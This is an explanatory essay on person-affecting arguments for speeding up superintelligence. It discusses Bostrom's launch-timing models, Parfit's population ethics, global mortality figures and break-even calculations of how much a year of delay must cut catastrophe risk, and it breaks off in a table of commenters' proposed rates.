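# Person-Affecting Arguments for Accelerating AI to Benefit People Alive Today

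## What is the argument for faster AI from the interests of people alive today?

The person-affecting argument for accelerating AI is that advanced AI should arrive sooner because of what it could do for people who are already alive. Most of them will die of aging or disease unless medicine improves greatly within their lifetimes. Proponents expect that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, including medical research, could make that improvement possible. On this view, each year of delay means that more people die whom superintelligence could have saved. But superintelligence might also kill everyone, including the people it was meant to save.

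How these two dangers compare depends partly on ethics. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through being better or worse for particular people. An impersonal view also counts the welfare of everyone who might come to exist, whoever they turn out to be. Take human extinction. Both views treat it as a terrible thing for the roughly eight billion people who would die. An impersonal view adds the loss of all the lives that would have followed, perhaps over billions of years, and that second loss is so large that it swamps the first. On a person-affecting view the second loss drops out, because there is nobody whose loss it is. Delay looks different too. If humanity waits eighty years for superintelligence and then flourishes for a million, the wait hardly registers on an impersonal view, yet most of the people who were alive at the start are dead. (Holders of person-affecting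 views disagree about whether some future people count as well.)

### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In deciding when to build superintelligence, the interests of people who already exist are the only ones that count, or they count most.
2. Without a transformation of medicine, most of these people will die of aging and disease within decades.
3. Superintelligence, if it goes well, would bring that transformation, and bring it sooner than other research would.
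4. Building it sooner adds some risk of catastrophe, but existing people can expect to lose less from the added risk than from waiting.
5. So it is better for existing people if superintelligence comes sooner.

Premises 2 to 4 are enough on their own to reach the conclusion. Someone with an impersonal view could accept that conclusion and still want to wait, because they think existing people are a tiny part of everyone who matters. Premise 1 adds that what is better for existing people is better overall, or at least that it should decide the matter.

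Premise 2 is close to common knowledge. Premise 3 is a forecast, and it could be wrong either because superintelligence does less for medicine than people hope or because ordinary research makes the same advances nearly as fast.

Premise 4 compares gambles, which are usually compared by expected value. A gamble's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a patient has two years to live, and an operation would kill her one time in five and otherwise give her twenty more years. Her expected remaining life is sixteen years with the operation and two without it. She may still refuse, since people can reasonably dislike risking the years they have, but she would give up fourteen expected years by doing so.

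Premise 4 concerns the risk added by moving faster, rather than the total risk. If superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone whether it comes this year or in ten years, waiting adds no safety. If the chance is 20 percent now but another year of safety research would halve it, there is a strong reason to wait, even if only existing people count. So two people can agree on the current danger and the ethics but disagree about timing, because they disagree about how much waiting would reduce the risk.

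### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months. The risk of a fatal cardiac event is small on any given day, but it grows and accumulates. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which several writers have used, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette goes home in good health, and people alive today don't have that option.

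Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient can tolerate, how heavily they discount later years, whether a more skillful surgeon might become available, and how much better life would be after a cure. Bostrom finds a counterpart to each factor in the decision about superintelligence. He models this decision as the choice of a launch date, a single moment when superintelligence goes into general use, though he accepts that the real process may be gradual and spread out.

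The comparison is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He is right that declining the gamble would not keep people safe. But the comparison makes the choice seem more urgent than his own figures do, since the heart patient has months left, while the average living person has forty years left in his simplest model. The patient also chooses only for himself, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk.

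### Three conclusions that people run together

"Faster is better" can mean at least three things, and each needs more support than the one before.

The weakest claim is that humanity should not ban superintelligence forever. Defending it requires comparing building superintelligence at some point with never building it. If only existing people count, never building it is the worse option unless catastrophe is very likely, because without superintelligence they will die on roughly the usual schedule. Few people explicitly defend a permanent ban. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, on Bostrom's reading, seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, but for people alive today a delay longer than a lifetime has the same effect as a ban.

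A stronger conclusion is that nobody should delay superintelligence. Whether this is right depends on how quickly safety work would lower the probability of catastrophe during the delay. The heart patient who has agreed to surgery may still sensibly wait a month for the better surgeon. One can also take the argument seriously and still favor delay. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, the author thinks AI development should ideally go a lot slower, but grants that the objection to a moratorium is important because about 150,000 people die each day.

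The strongest conclusion is that people should actively speed up AI so that superintelligence arrives sooner. This requires a view about when superintelligence would arrive by default, and about whether the methods of speeding it up, such as less testing, add dangers. The LessWrong post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* comes close to this conclusion. It argues that if getting the cures a year earlier would leave more than 60 million additional people alive to benefit, there is a serious case for building the AI systems as fast as possible. The post calls the underlying scenario a big assumption. Even if the scenario is granted, the 60 million figure measures only the benefit, and premise 4 also requires an estimate of the added risk.

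A person can favor faster AI development and still support some delay. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan for existing people is to move quickly until superintelligence is technically ready, then hold back the launch for a while.

### How the argument developed

Bostrom had set out most of the elements of this argument more than twenty years before the surgery comparison. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argued mainly from total utilitarianism, an impersonal view on which the best outcome is the one with the most well-being overall. On its most conservative count, every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that ensuring humanity eventually settles them matters far more than speeding up technological progress, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically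 cause lasts years or decades. Lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

In the paper's last section, Bostrom considered what changes for a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. If no living person has a real chance of surviving long enough to enjoy the resources of space, extinction would cut about forty years from each of six billion lives (the population at the time), a disaster he placed in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. However, he thought it unwise to put the chance of breakthroughs that would keep some living people alive that long below about 1 percent. Given that chance, existing people could lose an enormous future, either in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the breakthroughs come.

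Bostrom wrote that a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasize speed. When speed conflicts with safety, he argued, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of them dying in a global catastrophe. He did not say whether that balance would favor speed or safety, and much of the later debate is an attempt to work that out.

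His book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the same division to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the book's fourteenth chapter, explains that faster progress in computer hardware seems bad on balance from the impersonal perspective, while the person-affecting perspective favors speed because present people are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology may save them. The guide agrees that the person-affecting view probably favors speeding up many technologies. But once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life through specific technologies, it argues, people with this view should start to fear catastrophe again, since they have much more to lose. The case for speed is therefore strongest when living people have no other way to avoid dying. Bostrom's 2026 paper similarly notes that an effective anti-aging therapy from some other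 source could push the best launch date back considerably.

In September 2023, the argument appeared in a public debate over whether to pause AI development. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), collected posts on the question in its *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett contributed *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, which opposes a moratorium that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end. One of his reasons was that AI could make people alive today far richer and speed up cures for aging and disease, so ethical views that give these people significant weight often imply that delay is itself highly risky. But Barnett said he was quite uncertain about a brief pause, and he was sympathetic to licenses for powerful systems and compulsory liability insurance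 for AI companies.

A month later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this point without such reservations. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and called the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He also declared a belief in accelerationism, which he defined as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. Accelerationism is the strongest of the three conclusions, and the passage on AI offers little support for it. Andreessen listed causes of death that AI could fix, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, but he did not weigh the lives saved against any chance of catastrophe, so he left premise 4 undefended. He also does not hold a strict person-affecting view, since elsewhere in the manifesto he welcomes a population of 50 billion or more.

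In 2024, Barnett explicitly linked the argument to person-affecting ethics in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running thread of short posts. He supposed that some effective altruists might favor caution because they care most about existing humans and fear that AI will kill them. But he argued that the same concern could easily favor acceleration, since AI could also lengthen and enrich those people's lives. Two months later he described his own position as more mixed. He valued existing people substantially but not overwhelmingly, and did not think he would cure aging if doing so raised the probability of human extinction by 40 percentage points.

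A mixed view like this one needs further support, because giving extra weight to the living is not enough to offset the future populations in Bostrom's estimates. His 2003 paper allows for 10²³ biological humans in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Even if each of today's eight billion people counted a million times over, their total would still be more than ten million times smaller. Barnett (2026) offers a different kind of reason in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He justifies acceleration largely by its benefits to the billions of people alive today, and he gives little weight to effects over billions of years because nobody can predict them. Someone who cares a good deal about future generations could accept this reasoning, because it supports premise 1 as a practical rule and does not depend on the claim that future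 people do not count.

Barnett also says in that post that he would change his mind and accept a one-year delay if it lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but that he would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. The first delay lowers the risk a hundred times as much per year as the second, so people who share his ethics could still disagree about a pause that falls in the wide range between them.

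### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the argument in far more detail than his earlier writing, but it stops well short of calling for superintelligence to be built as fast as possible. The paper leaves out considerations he labels "arcane", such as the simulation hypothesis, aliens and digital minds with moral status, although he regards them as relevant and important. It also considers only the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for future work. In a note at the start of the LessWrong version, he concedes that this work "might never get done", and that anyone who wants to know which timeline is best all things considered would have to include other important factors. This is a large omission because, if his 2003 reasoning holds, an impersonal analysis would put safety far ahead of speed.

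He also varies in how confidently he states the central claim. In the working paper on his own site, he writes that "it becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the same sentence of the LessWrong version, he uses "plausible" instead of "clear". "Plausible" fits the argument better, since the result depends on assumptions about medicine and safety research that nobody can yet check.

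Bostrom states that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. His models assume that someone can choose the launch date, but nobody has full control over it. Attempts to change the date also have side effects. A badly designed pause might drive the work into secret programs or turn into a permanent ban. He summarizes his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly toward the capability, then be prepared to slow down before full deployment, because he thinks a brief pause could do the most good at that stage.

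## Whose interests count on a person-affecting view?

Premise 1 of the argument puts people who already exist ahead of everyone else. Many people with person-affecting views would not accept it in that form. They agree that a better outcome must be better for someone, which Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, calls the Person Affecting Restriction. The restriction doesn't specify who that someone can be, and they disagree about whether the interests of a girl who will be born in 2035 bear on a decision today.

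Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* sorts these views by which people they treat as "extra", meaning people whose welfare does not matter in the same way as everyone else's.

- On presentism, future people are extra. Only people alive at the time of the choice count.
- On necessitarianism, anyone whose existence depends on the choice is extra. Only people who will exist under every option count.
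- On actualism, merely possible people are extra. The girl counts today if she really will be born, and otherwise she does not.
- On comparativism, which takes outcomes two at a time, anyone who exists in only one of the two is extra.

Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* shaped the modern debate, distinguishes narrow from wide principles in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). His strong narrow principle holds that an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. His weak narrow principle holds that an outcome is in one way worse if it would be worse for people. Both compare how the same people fare. His wide principle holds that an outcome is in one way worse if it would benefit people less, and he counts being brought into a good life as a benefit. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) observe that the implications of the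 person-affecting restriction differ radically depending on whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Someone who thinks existing can be better may accept the restriction and still care about every future generation.

### How the pace of AI changes who is born

Each person grows from one egg and one sperm, and neither cell lasts long. If a couple had conceived even a few seconds later, they would very probably have had a different child. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts, Gregory Kavka called this the precariousness of existence, and Parfit asked how many people could truly claim they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

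Superintelligence would presumably disrupt daily life at least as much as the car did. If developers launched it this year, people would change jobs, move house, meet different partners and go to bed at different times. Within a year or two, nearly every newborn would be someone who would not have existed if the launch had been delayed by ten years.

Parfit imagines Clare, who can conceive now and have a child who will die at forty, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, whose forty years would be well worth living and who would otherwise never exist. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that something can be bad only if it is bad for someone.

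The same goes for a hurried launch that kills nobody but leaves everyone born after 2040 with short, restricted lives that are still worth living. None of those people could correctly say that a slower launch would have been better for them. Parfit named this the non-identity problem. His own large-scale example is a cheap energy policy that causes floods and heat waves that kill many people centuries later. The narrow principles imply that choosing this policy does not make things worse, which Parfit thought was clearly false.

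### Launch now or wait ten years

Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, that launching superintelligence today has a 10 percent chance of killing them all, and that a successful launch would end deaths from ordinary causes. Waiting ten years would halve the risk, but in the meantime about 640 million of the people alive today would die of ordinary causes and 1.3 billion people would be born.

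| People alive today | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths before launch | 0 | 0.64 billion |
| Still alive at launch | 8.2 billion | 7.56 billion |
| Catastrophe probability | 10% | 5% |
| Expected deaths in a catastrophe | 0.82 billion | 0.38 billion |
| Total expected deaths | 0.82 billion | 1.02 billion |

A presentist considers only the figures in this table and would launch now, which saves about 200 million more people in expectation than waiting ten years. She would wait only if the delay reduced the probability of catastrophe to below about 2.4 percent.

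A necessitarian also counts children already in the womb, since they were conceived before the choice. If there are 100 million of them, counting them adds 10 million expected deaths if we launch and 5 million if we wait, a difference too small to change which option she favors. Hardly anyone else will exist under both options, because the choice affects who is conceived later, so she agrees with the presentist that we should launch. If the same people were going to be born either way, she would have to count all of them, and waiting would make them all safer.

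In a choice between two options, comparativists count the same people as necessitarians and reach the same answer. People who want to minimize harm do too, if they measure harm by how far each person falls short of what they could have had, because people born during the delay could not have had anything better.

Actualism is harder to apply. If humanity waits, the 1.3 billion newcomers are actual people, and 95 percent of them can expect very long lives. An actualist who thinks a good life is better for a person than no life will judge that waiting was right by a wide margin. But if humanity launches now, those newcomers never become actual. The actual people are today's population and whoever is born after the launch, and for them launching was right. Whichever choice is made therefore turns out to be right, which is little help to a person still deciding. Thornley notes this feature of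 the view, which philosophers call strong actualism. An actualist can escape it by denying that existence can be better for anyone than non-existence, in which case the interests of existing people decide the question in favor of launching.

On Parfit's wide principle, future lives count as benefits. Let F be the number of people, in billions, who would be born from now on if no catastrophe happened, and assume it is the same under both options. Launching now gives long lives to an expected 0.9 × (8.2 + F) billion people, and waiting gives them to 0.95 × (7.56 + F) billion. Among people alive today, launching gives about 0.2 billion more long lives, but every future person is five percentage points more likely to get one if humanity waits. Waiting therefore becomes better once F exceeds about four billion, or roughly thirty years of births at the current pace. Giving future people less weight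 raises that number in proportion. Anyone who expects humanity to keep having children for a century after a successful launch should then prefer to wait.

Parfit would probably have agreed. He imagined everyone choosing to live for a thousand years by a method that left them unable to have children, so that human history ended with them. He thought this would probably make things go much worse, because the benefit to those people would be much smaller than the benefit of humanity's survival to the very many people who could have lived later. He added that it would be similarly wrong to increase or ignore existential risks. So a person-affecting view supports faster AI only if it is presentist or narrow in some other way.

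All these verdicts are based on expected numbers of deaths or lives, the simplest way to handle risk. Thornley points out that how to extend person-affecting views to risky choices is still an open question.

### Why people hold narrow views

Jan Narveson gave the best-known statement of the intuition in 1973, writing that people are in favor of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". A couple who decides against having a child does not wrong anyone, however happy the child would have been. Arrhenius also quotes a conceptual argument from John Broome. If it were better for a person to live than never to have lived, never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for.

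Narrow views also avoid some extreme demands on existing people. Thornley describes a choice in which everyone alive could slightly raise the chance that humanity flourishes for a billion years by making their own lives barely worth living. Expected total utilitarianism requires this sacrifice even if the chance of success is less than one in a million. What he calls hard views forbid it, because they forbid harming existing people in order to create happy ones. Soft views may permit it but do not require it. A soft view might therefore allow either choice in the ten-year example.

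The EA Forum post *Repugnance and replacement* gives a reason to favor presentism and narrow necessitarianism. Many other views, including many person-affecting ones, in principle endorse killing people against their will and replacing them with far better-off beings. Presentists avoid this implication because the replacements do not yet exist, so their interests cannot count in favor of the killing.

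Narrow views also seem to explain the procreation asymmetry, which Pummer defines in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* as the view that there is a moral requirement not to create miserable people but none to create happy people. The asymmetry matters for AI because some launches might leave later generations in misery without killing anyone. Someone who accepts it would count that possibility against launching, but would not count the happy generations that might follow a success in favor of launching. The ten-year example leaves out the possibility of misery because its only bad outcome is death.

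The asymmetry is hard to defend, however. Arrhenius shows that Broome's argument applies equally to miserable lives, since if a miserable person had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was better. Parfit allows that all benefits and harms might be comparative, but thinks it implausible that only benefits are. On his account, a person who comes to exist and has a good life receives something good in itself, even though nobody would have been deprived of it if she had never existed.

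### Objections from later lives

The narrow view has worse implications without the asymmetry. Arrhenius compares two futures that are equally good for everyone alive now. In one, all later people have hellish lives, and in the other, a different set of people have excellent lives. A strict comparativist has to call the two futures equal or incomparable, since nobody who exists in both is better off in either. The asymmetry would solve this problem, but it no longer helps when Arrhenius changes the hellish lives to ones barely worth living.

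Some philosophers accept such results. David Boonin agrees that these choices can make things go much worse but denies that they are wrong when they are worse for no one. He admits that this is hard to believe when an energy policy makes people today slightly more comfortable but kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later. Parfit replies that an act is wrong if it makes things go much worse and some alternative would have been worse for no one and had no other moral flaw.

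Another response pairs people across the two futures, so that the child Clare has now corresponds to the one she would have later. Thornley calls such views "wide", though Parfit uses the word differently. They imply that Clare should wait. Applied to AI, the same pairing matches most of the people born after an early launch with people born after a late one, so those people's safety counts. A narrow view revised in this way can easily favor delay, for much the same reason as Parfit's wide principle does.

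The best defense of premise 1 probably rests on Parfit's own distinction between how good an outcome is and what people ought to do. A parent ought to save her own child rather than several strangers' children, although it would be better if more children lived. Similarly, Parfit finds it fairly plausible that people ought to give some lesser benefits to those who exist now rather than greater benefits to future people, as long as they do not claim to be making things go better. This view gives existing people priority while still giving future people's interests some weight. Parfit also warns that if each generation acts this way, the generations may together wreck the Earth.

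A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper makes a similar complaint about the past. If earlier generations had reasoned from the person-affecting stance, the commenter argues, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. This is unfair to the stance as Bostrom models it, because a slim chance of a cure would rarely outweigh a large risk of death, even for the people taking it. Those generations would, however, have left their descendants out of the calculation. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the stance all things considered. He sees it as a possible part of a more complex view, or as one caucus in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision.

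### Going round in circles

Parfit's other main objection is that narrow principles can rank outcomes in a circle. Suppose only two of three people will ever exist. In outcome A, Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80. In B, Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60. In C, Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80. A is worse than B for Tom and better for no one. B is worse than C for Harry, and C is worse than A for Dick. So each outcome is worse than one of the others, although each gives one person 60 years and another 80.

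Launch dates can produce the same circle. Change the catastrophe probabilities in the earlier example to 17 percent now, 9.5 percent in ten years and 1 percent in twenty, and suppose that another 700 million of today's people would die in the second decade. (For simplicity, none of the newcomers die before launch.)

| Expected survivors | Launch now | Wait ten years | Wait twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
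| People alive today | 6.81 billion | 6.84 billion | 6.79 billion |
| People alive today and those born in the first decade | (does not apply) | 8.02 billion | 8.08 billion |

A comparativist counts only people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared. When the choice is between launching now and waiting, those are the people alive today. On their interests alone, waiting ten years is better than launching now, which is better than waiting twenty. But the 1.3 billion people born in the next decade exist whether humanity waits ten years or twenty, so they count when those two options are compared, and waiting twenty years then comes out better than waiting ten. The figures have to be chosen to produce this circular ranking, but none of them is bizarre.

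The philosopher Larry Temkin suggests that which outcome is better can depend on which others are available. With only A and B available, B would be better, but with all three available, they would be equally good. Parfit objects that saving ten lives is better than saving five whether or not anyone can do either, so the goodness of outcomes cannot vary in this way. He allows that what people ought to do may vary, and comparativists usually add a rule for choices among three or more options. This problem is easier for presentists, because they fix in advance whose interests count. At the time of the choice, they rank launching in ten years first, launching now second and launching in twenty years last.

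Thornley's own objection applies to presentists as well. It relies on fission, an imaginary process in which one person divides into two or more people, each continuous with the original. Suppose someone could divide into a thousand people with lives barely worth living. If the thousand count as continuations of a person who already exists, then their welfare matters, and the view may demand large sacrifices to produce many such lives. Avoiding such demands was one of the attractions of person-affecting views. If the thousand count as additional people, the view disregards lives that the original person may have reason to care about much as she cares about her own future, and it no longer seems very person-affecting.

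This is only a rough statement of the dilemma, and a defender can answer that people do not in fact divide. That answer works less well for someone who hopes that superintelligence will lead to mind uploading with backup copies, which Bostrom mentions among the more radical possibilities.

### Verdicts that change as people are born

Presentists avoid the circle at any one moment but can run into it over time. The presentist in the last table, for example, decides to wait ten years. By then the 1.3 billion newcomers exist, so she must count them, and by her own standard it is now better to wait another decade. She ends up launching in year twenty, the date she originally ranked last.

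If a presentist foresees this, her best initial plan may be to launch immediately. She can have the ten-year wait only if she can bind her future self or her successors, and launching now is better for today's people than waiting twenty years. So she can have reason to accept a 17 percent risk of catastrophe, even though she thinks a moderate delay would be better, because she expects people who share her ethics to extend the delay. Parfit would say that the mistake comes earlier in this reasoning, because he argues that how good an outcome is cannot depend on when people compare it with the alternatives. People who count the newcomers from the start, as Parfit's wide principle does, have no reason to revise the plan when those newcomers are born.

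Another commenter on Bostrom's paper thinks the revisions could go on forever. If the average person always has forty years left and the model's recommended delay is three years, then a year later the recommended delay will still be three years, and the launch will never happen.

This would follow if nothing else changed during the year, but the reason for waiting was that the risk would fall. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. After one year the risk is 45 percent and the best remaining wait is 8.4 years, so the planned launch date stays the same. If the risk does not fall at all, a finite delay is never the best choice in the model. It is better to launch at once or, if the danger is extreme enough, never to launch.

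New births could still delay the best launch date, as in the table, because newcomers are young and can wait longer. But the effect is limited: if everyone in Bostrom's model had seventy years left instead of forty, the best date would be about five years later.

There is also a limit to how long the revisions can continue, because a further year of delay cannot save more people than a launch today would be expected to kill. In the ten-year example, about 0.8 percent of the population dies of ordinary causes each year. Once the probability of catastrophe is below that, more people would die during another year of waiting than the delay could save, even if it made the launch perfectly safe. This is why the presentist stops at year twenty in the example with three dates. Another decade could save at most 1 percent of the people then alive, and far more than that would die while waiting.

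Endless postponement needs some other cause. The risk might stop falling at a level that still seems too high, or each new generation of AI might raise it again as fast as safety work reduces it. Bostrom suggests a psychological cause in a footnote. People who put far more weight on today's dangers than on next year's could postpone the launch each time the date arrived, much as someone who has resolved to swim may balk at the cold water. He adds that something similar could happen without this inconsistency if the people in charge were always healthy and not very old, since each new group would have its own reasons to wait. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

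## How many people die during each year of delay?

About 63 million people now die each year. Statistics Times (2025), using the UN's World Population Prospects 2024, gives a projection of 63.14 million deaths for 2025, or 172,975 a day. That is the UN's latest revision, and Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) lists July 2027 as the expected date for new figures. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease Study separately estimate 60.1 million deaths in 2023, or about 165,000 a day. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, lies between the two. The older figure of 150,000 a day, repeated in the Planned Obsolescence post, is about 13 percent below the UN projection.

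### Who dies, and where

Kuruc and Manley point out in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging* that most people who die each year are over 70. Children under five account for 4.67 million deaths, about 8 percent of the total. The share of deaths at age 80 or later was 17 percent in 1995, and the United Nations expects it to exceed half by the late 2050s.

Poor countries do not always have higher death rates than rich ones. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, estimates that in 2026 Europe has 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people and Africa has 7.5, because 21 percent of Europeans are over 65, against 4 percent of Africans. But Africans die much younger on average, with a life expectancy of 64.4 years, compared with 79.6 in Europe. INED's birth and infant mortality rates imply that about 2 million of Africa's 12 million yearly deaths are of babies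 under one, compared with roughly 20,000 of Europe's 8.5 million. Deseret News (2025), citing the Global Burden of Disease Study, reports that life expectancy reaches the 80s in high-income areas and is as low as 62 in sub-Saharan Africa.

Heart disease and stroke are the two leading causes of death worldwide. COVID-19 overtook them in 2021 but had fallen to twentieth place by 2023. Long-term illnesses such as heart disease, cancer and dementia cause well over 80% of deaths in rich countries. In the poorest countries they cause less than half, because infections and complications of birth still kill so many people.

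### What counts as a death from aging

Doctors usually record a disease such as a stroke or a tumor as the cause of death, and rarely aging itself. But from about age 30, a person's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so at 86 it is more than a hundred times what it was at 30. Kuruc and Manley attribute this to senescence, the deterioration that occurs when damage to cells builds up faster than the body can repair it. A death from aging, in this sense, is one that would have been very unlikely in a younger body.

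The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularized the claim that aging causes about two thirds of all deaths, or 100,000 out of 150,000 a day. Adding up deaths from diseases that seldom kill young adults gives roughly this share. Each year, heart and circulatory disease kills about 19 million people, cancer 10 million, chronic lung disease 4 million, and diabetes, kidney disease and dementia together 5 million. The total is 38 million, or 63 percent of the roughly 60 million deaths a year.

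The sorting is crude because it counts a 25-year-old's death from leukemia as a death from aging but leaves out a 90-year-old's death from pneumonia. Kuruc and Manley note that old age is also a major risk factor for dying of infections and accidents.

Another method is to estimate how many people would die if nobody's risk rose with age. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year, which is also the rate Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. At that rate, a world of 8.3 billion people would have about 5.8 million deaths a year. Subtracting these and the deaths of young children from the current total leaves about 53 million deaths, or 83 percent of the total. Doubling the young-adult rate to allow for conditions in poorer countries lowers the share to 74 percent. So two thirds is, if anything, a low estimate.

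### Why the yearly total will rise

In the UN figures, yearly deaths rise from a low of 46 million in 1962 to a projected 122.9 million in 2100. They have risen by 35 percent since 1950 because there are more people and more of them are old, even though the death rate adjusted for age has fallen by about two thirds. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) explain in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* that deaths will eventually outnumber births and the world's population will shrink.

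A presentist would still count more than half of the deaths projected for 2100 if more than half come at age 80 or later, because those people are already alive. Nearly all of today's 8.3 billion people will die within ninety years with current medicine, an average of more than 90 million a year. Far more of them would die during a year of delay in the 2050s than during a year of delay now.

### The break-even risk reduction

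Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, that 62 million of them die during a one-year delay, and that a successful launch at the start of the year would have saved them all. Each percentage point of probability that a catastrophe kills everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths as it allows, the delay must therefore lower that probability by 62/82, or about 0.76, percentage points. This break-even risk reduction equals the share of the population that dies in a year.

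The sum slightly overstates the cost of waiting, because some of the people who die during the delay would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. Let *p* be the catastrophe probability if launch comes now, *d* the share of people who die during the year, and *r* the reduction in risk. Launching now kills a share *p* of the population in expectation. Waiting costs *d*, plus the reduced risk to those who are left:

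*d* + (1 − *d*)(*p* − *r*)

Waiting is better when this is less than *p*, which means that *r* must be greater than *d*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*). That means *r* must exceed 0.61 percentage points if the starting risk is 20 percent, or 0.38 percentage points if it is 50 percent.

To justify a year's delay, safety work has to remove about 3 percent of the initial risk if that risk is 20 percent, but more than a third of it if the risk is 2 percent. People who think superintelligence is already fairly safe therefore need safety work to remove a much larger share of the risk in that year to justify waiting.

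The bar is proportional to the number of deaths a launch would prevent. If a launch would prevent only the two thirds of deaths usually attributed to aging, the bar falls to about 0.5 points. A strict presentist should also leave out the babies who are born and die during the year of delay. They number at most about three million, and excluding them lowers the bar by about 0.04 points.

A larger discrepancy comes from Bostrom's timing models, which give everyone a constant mortality hazard of 1/40 per year. This produces the right average of about forty remaining years, but it also implies that 2.5 percent of people, or 205 million, die in the first year of waiting. The true figure is less than a third of that, because today's population is fairly young and most of its deaths will come later. Someone who used his hazard to calculate the break-even risk reduction would require the first year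 of delay to lower risk by 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.76.

### The same sum in life years

A count of deaths gives a newborn's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, a paper from the Global Burden of Disease Study, also measures years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by a standard life expectancy for that age. On this measure, a death at 90 counts for a few years and a death in infancy for more than 80.

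How much this matters depends on how much longer the people saved by superintelligence would live. Suppose they gained only the normal remaining life expectancy for their age. A baby would gain about 70 years and an 80-year-old eight or nine. Given the ages at which people die worldwide, 20 years is a reasonable guess for the average. A year of delay then loses 62 million × 20, or 1.24 billion, life years. A catastrophe would take about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion in all. The first total is 0.38% of the second, so a year of delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.38 percentage points to break even, half the earlier figure.

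This still leaves out a benefit of waiting, since everyone who survives the year gets to live it before facing the risk. J Bostock, a commenter on LessWrong, made a similar point about a pause that only postpones a disaster. With a 10 percent risk, postponing the launch by a year saves about 0.82 billion life years in expectation, even if the risk never falls. That offsets most of the loss from waiting, so the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay drops to about 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is above roughly 13 percent, the first year of waiting is worthwhile even without safety progress.

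Now suppose that superintelligence would rejuvenate everyone, so that each person could expect Bostrom's 1,400 years whatever their age today. An 85-year-old who dies during the delay would lose as much as a child who dies then, or as anyone who dies in a catastrophe. The 1,400 years therefore cancel out in the division, and one ordinary year of life before the launch is small by comparison, so the bar stays close to the one calculated from deaths.

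| Break-even reduction for a one-year delay, in percentage points | Starting risk 2% | Starting risk 10% | Starting risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting deaths | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Life years, ordinary remaining lifespan | 0.33 | 0.1 | None needed |
| Life years, everyone rejuvenated | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

If one cares about years of life, the usual figure of about 0.75 depends on superintelligence bringing rejuvenation. People who expect it to bring only good but ordinary medicine should accept delay in exchange for much smaller gains in safety.

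### The rates people have proposed

KatjaGrace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, argued that people who want to speed up AI and people who want to slow it down mostly want the same things, so whoever gets control wins only if they are right about the danger. Several commenters replied that the two sides also have different values, and some of them said how much they thought a year of delay should improve safety.

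| Commenter | Risk reduction that would justify a year of delay, in percentage points | Values or assumptions behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Riggs | 1 | Equal concern for everyone alive |
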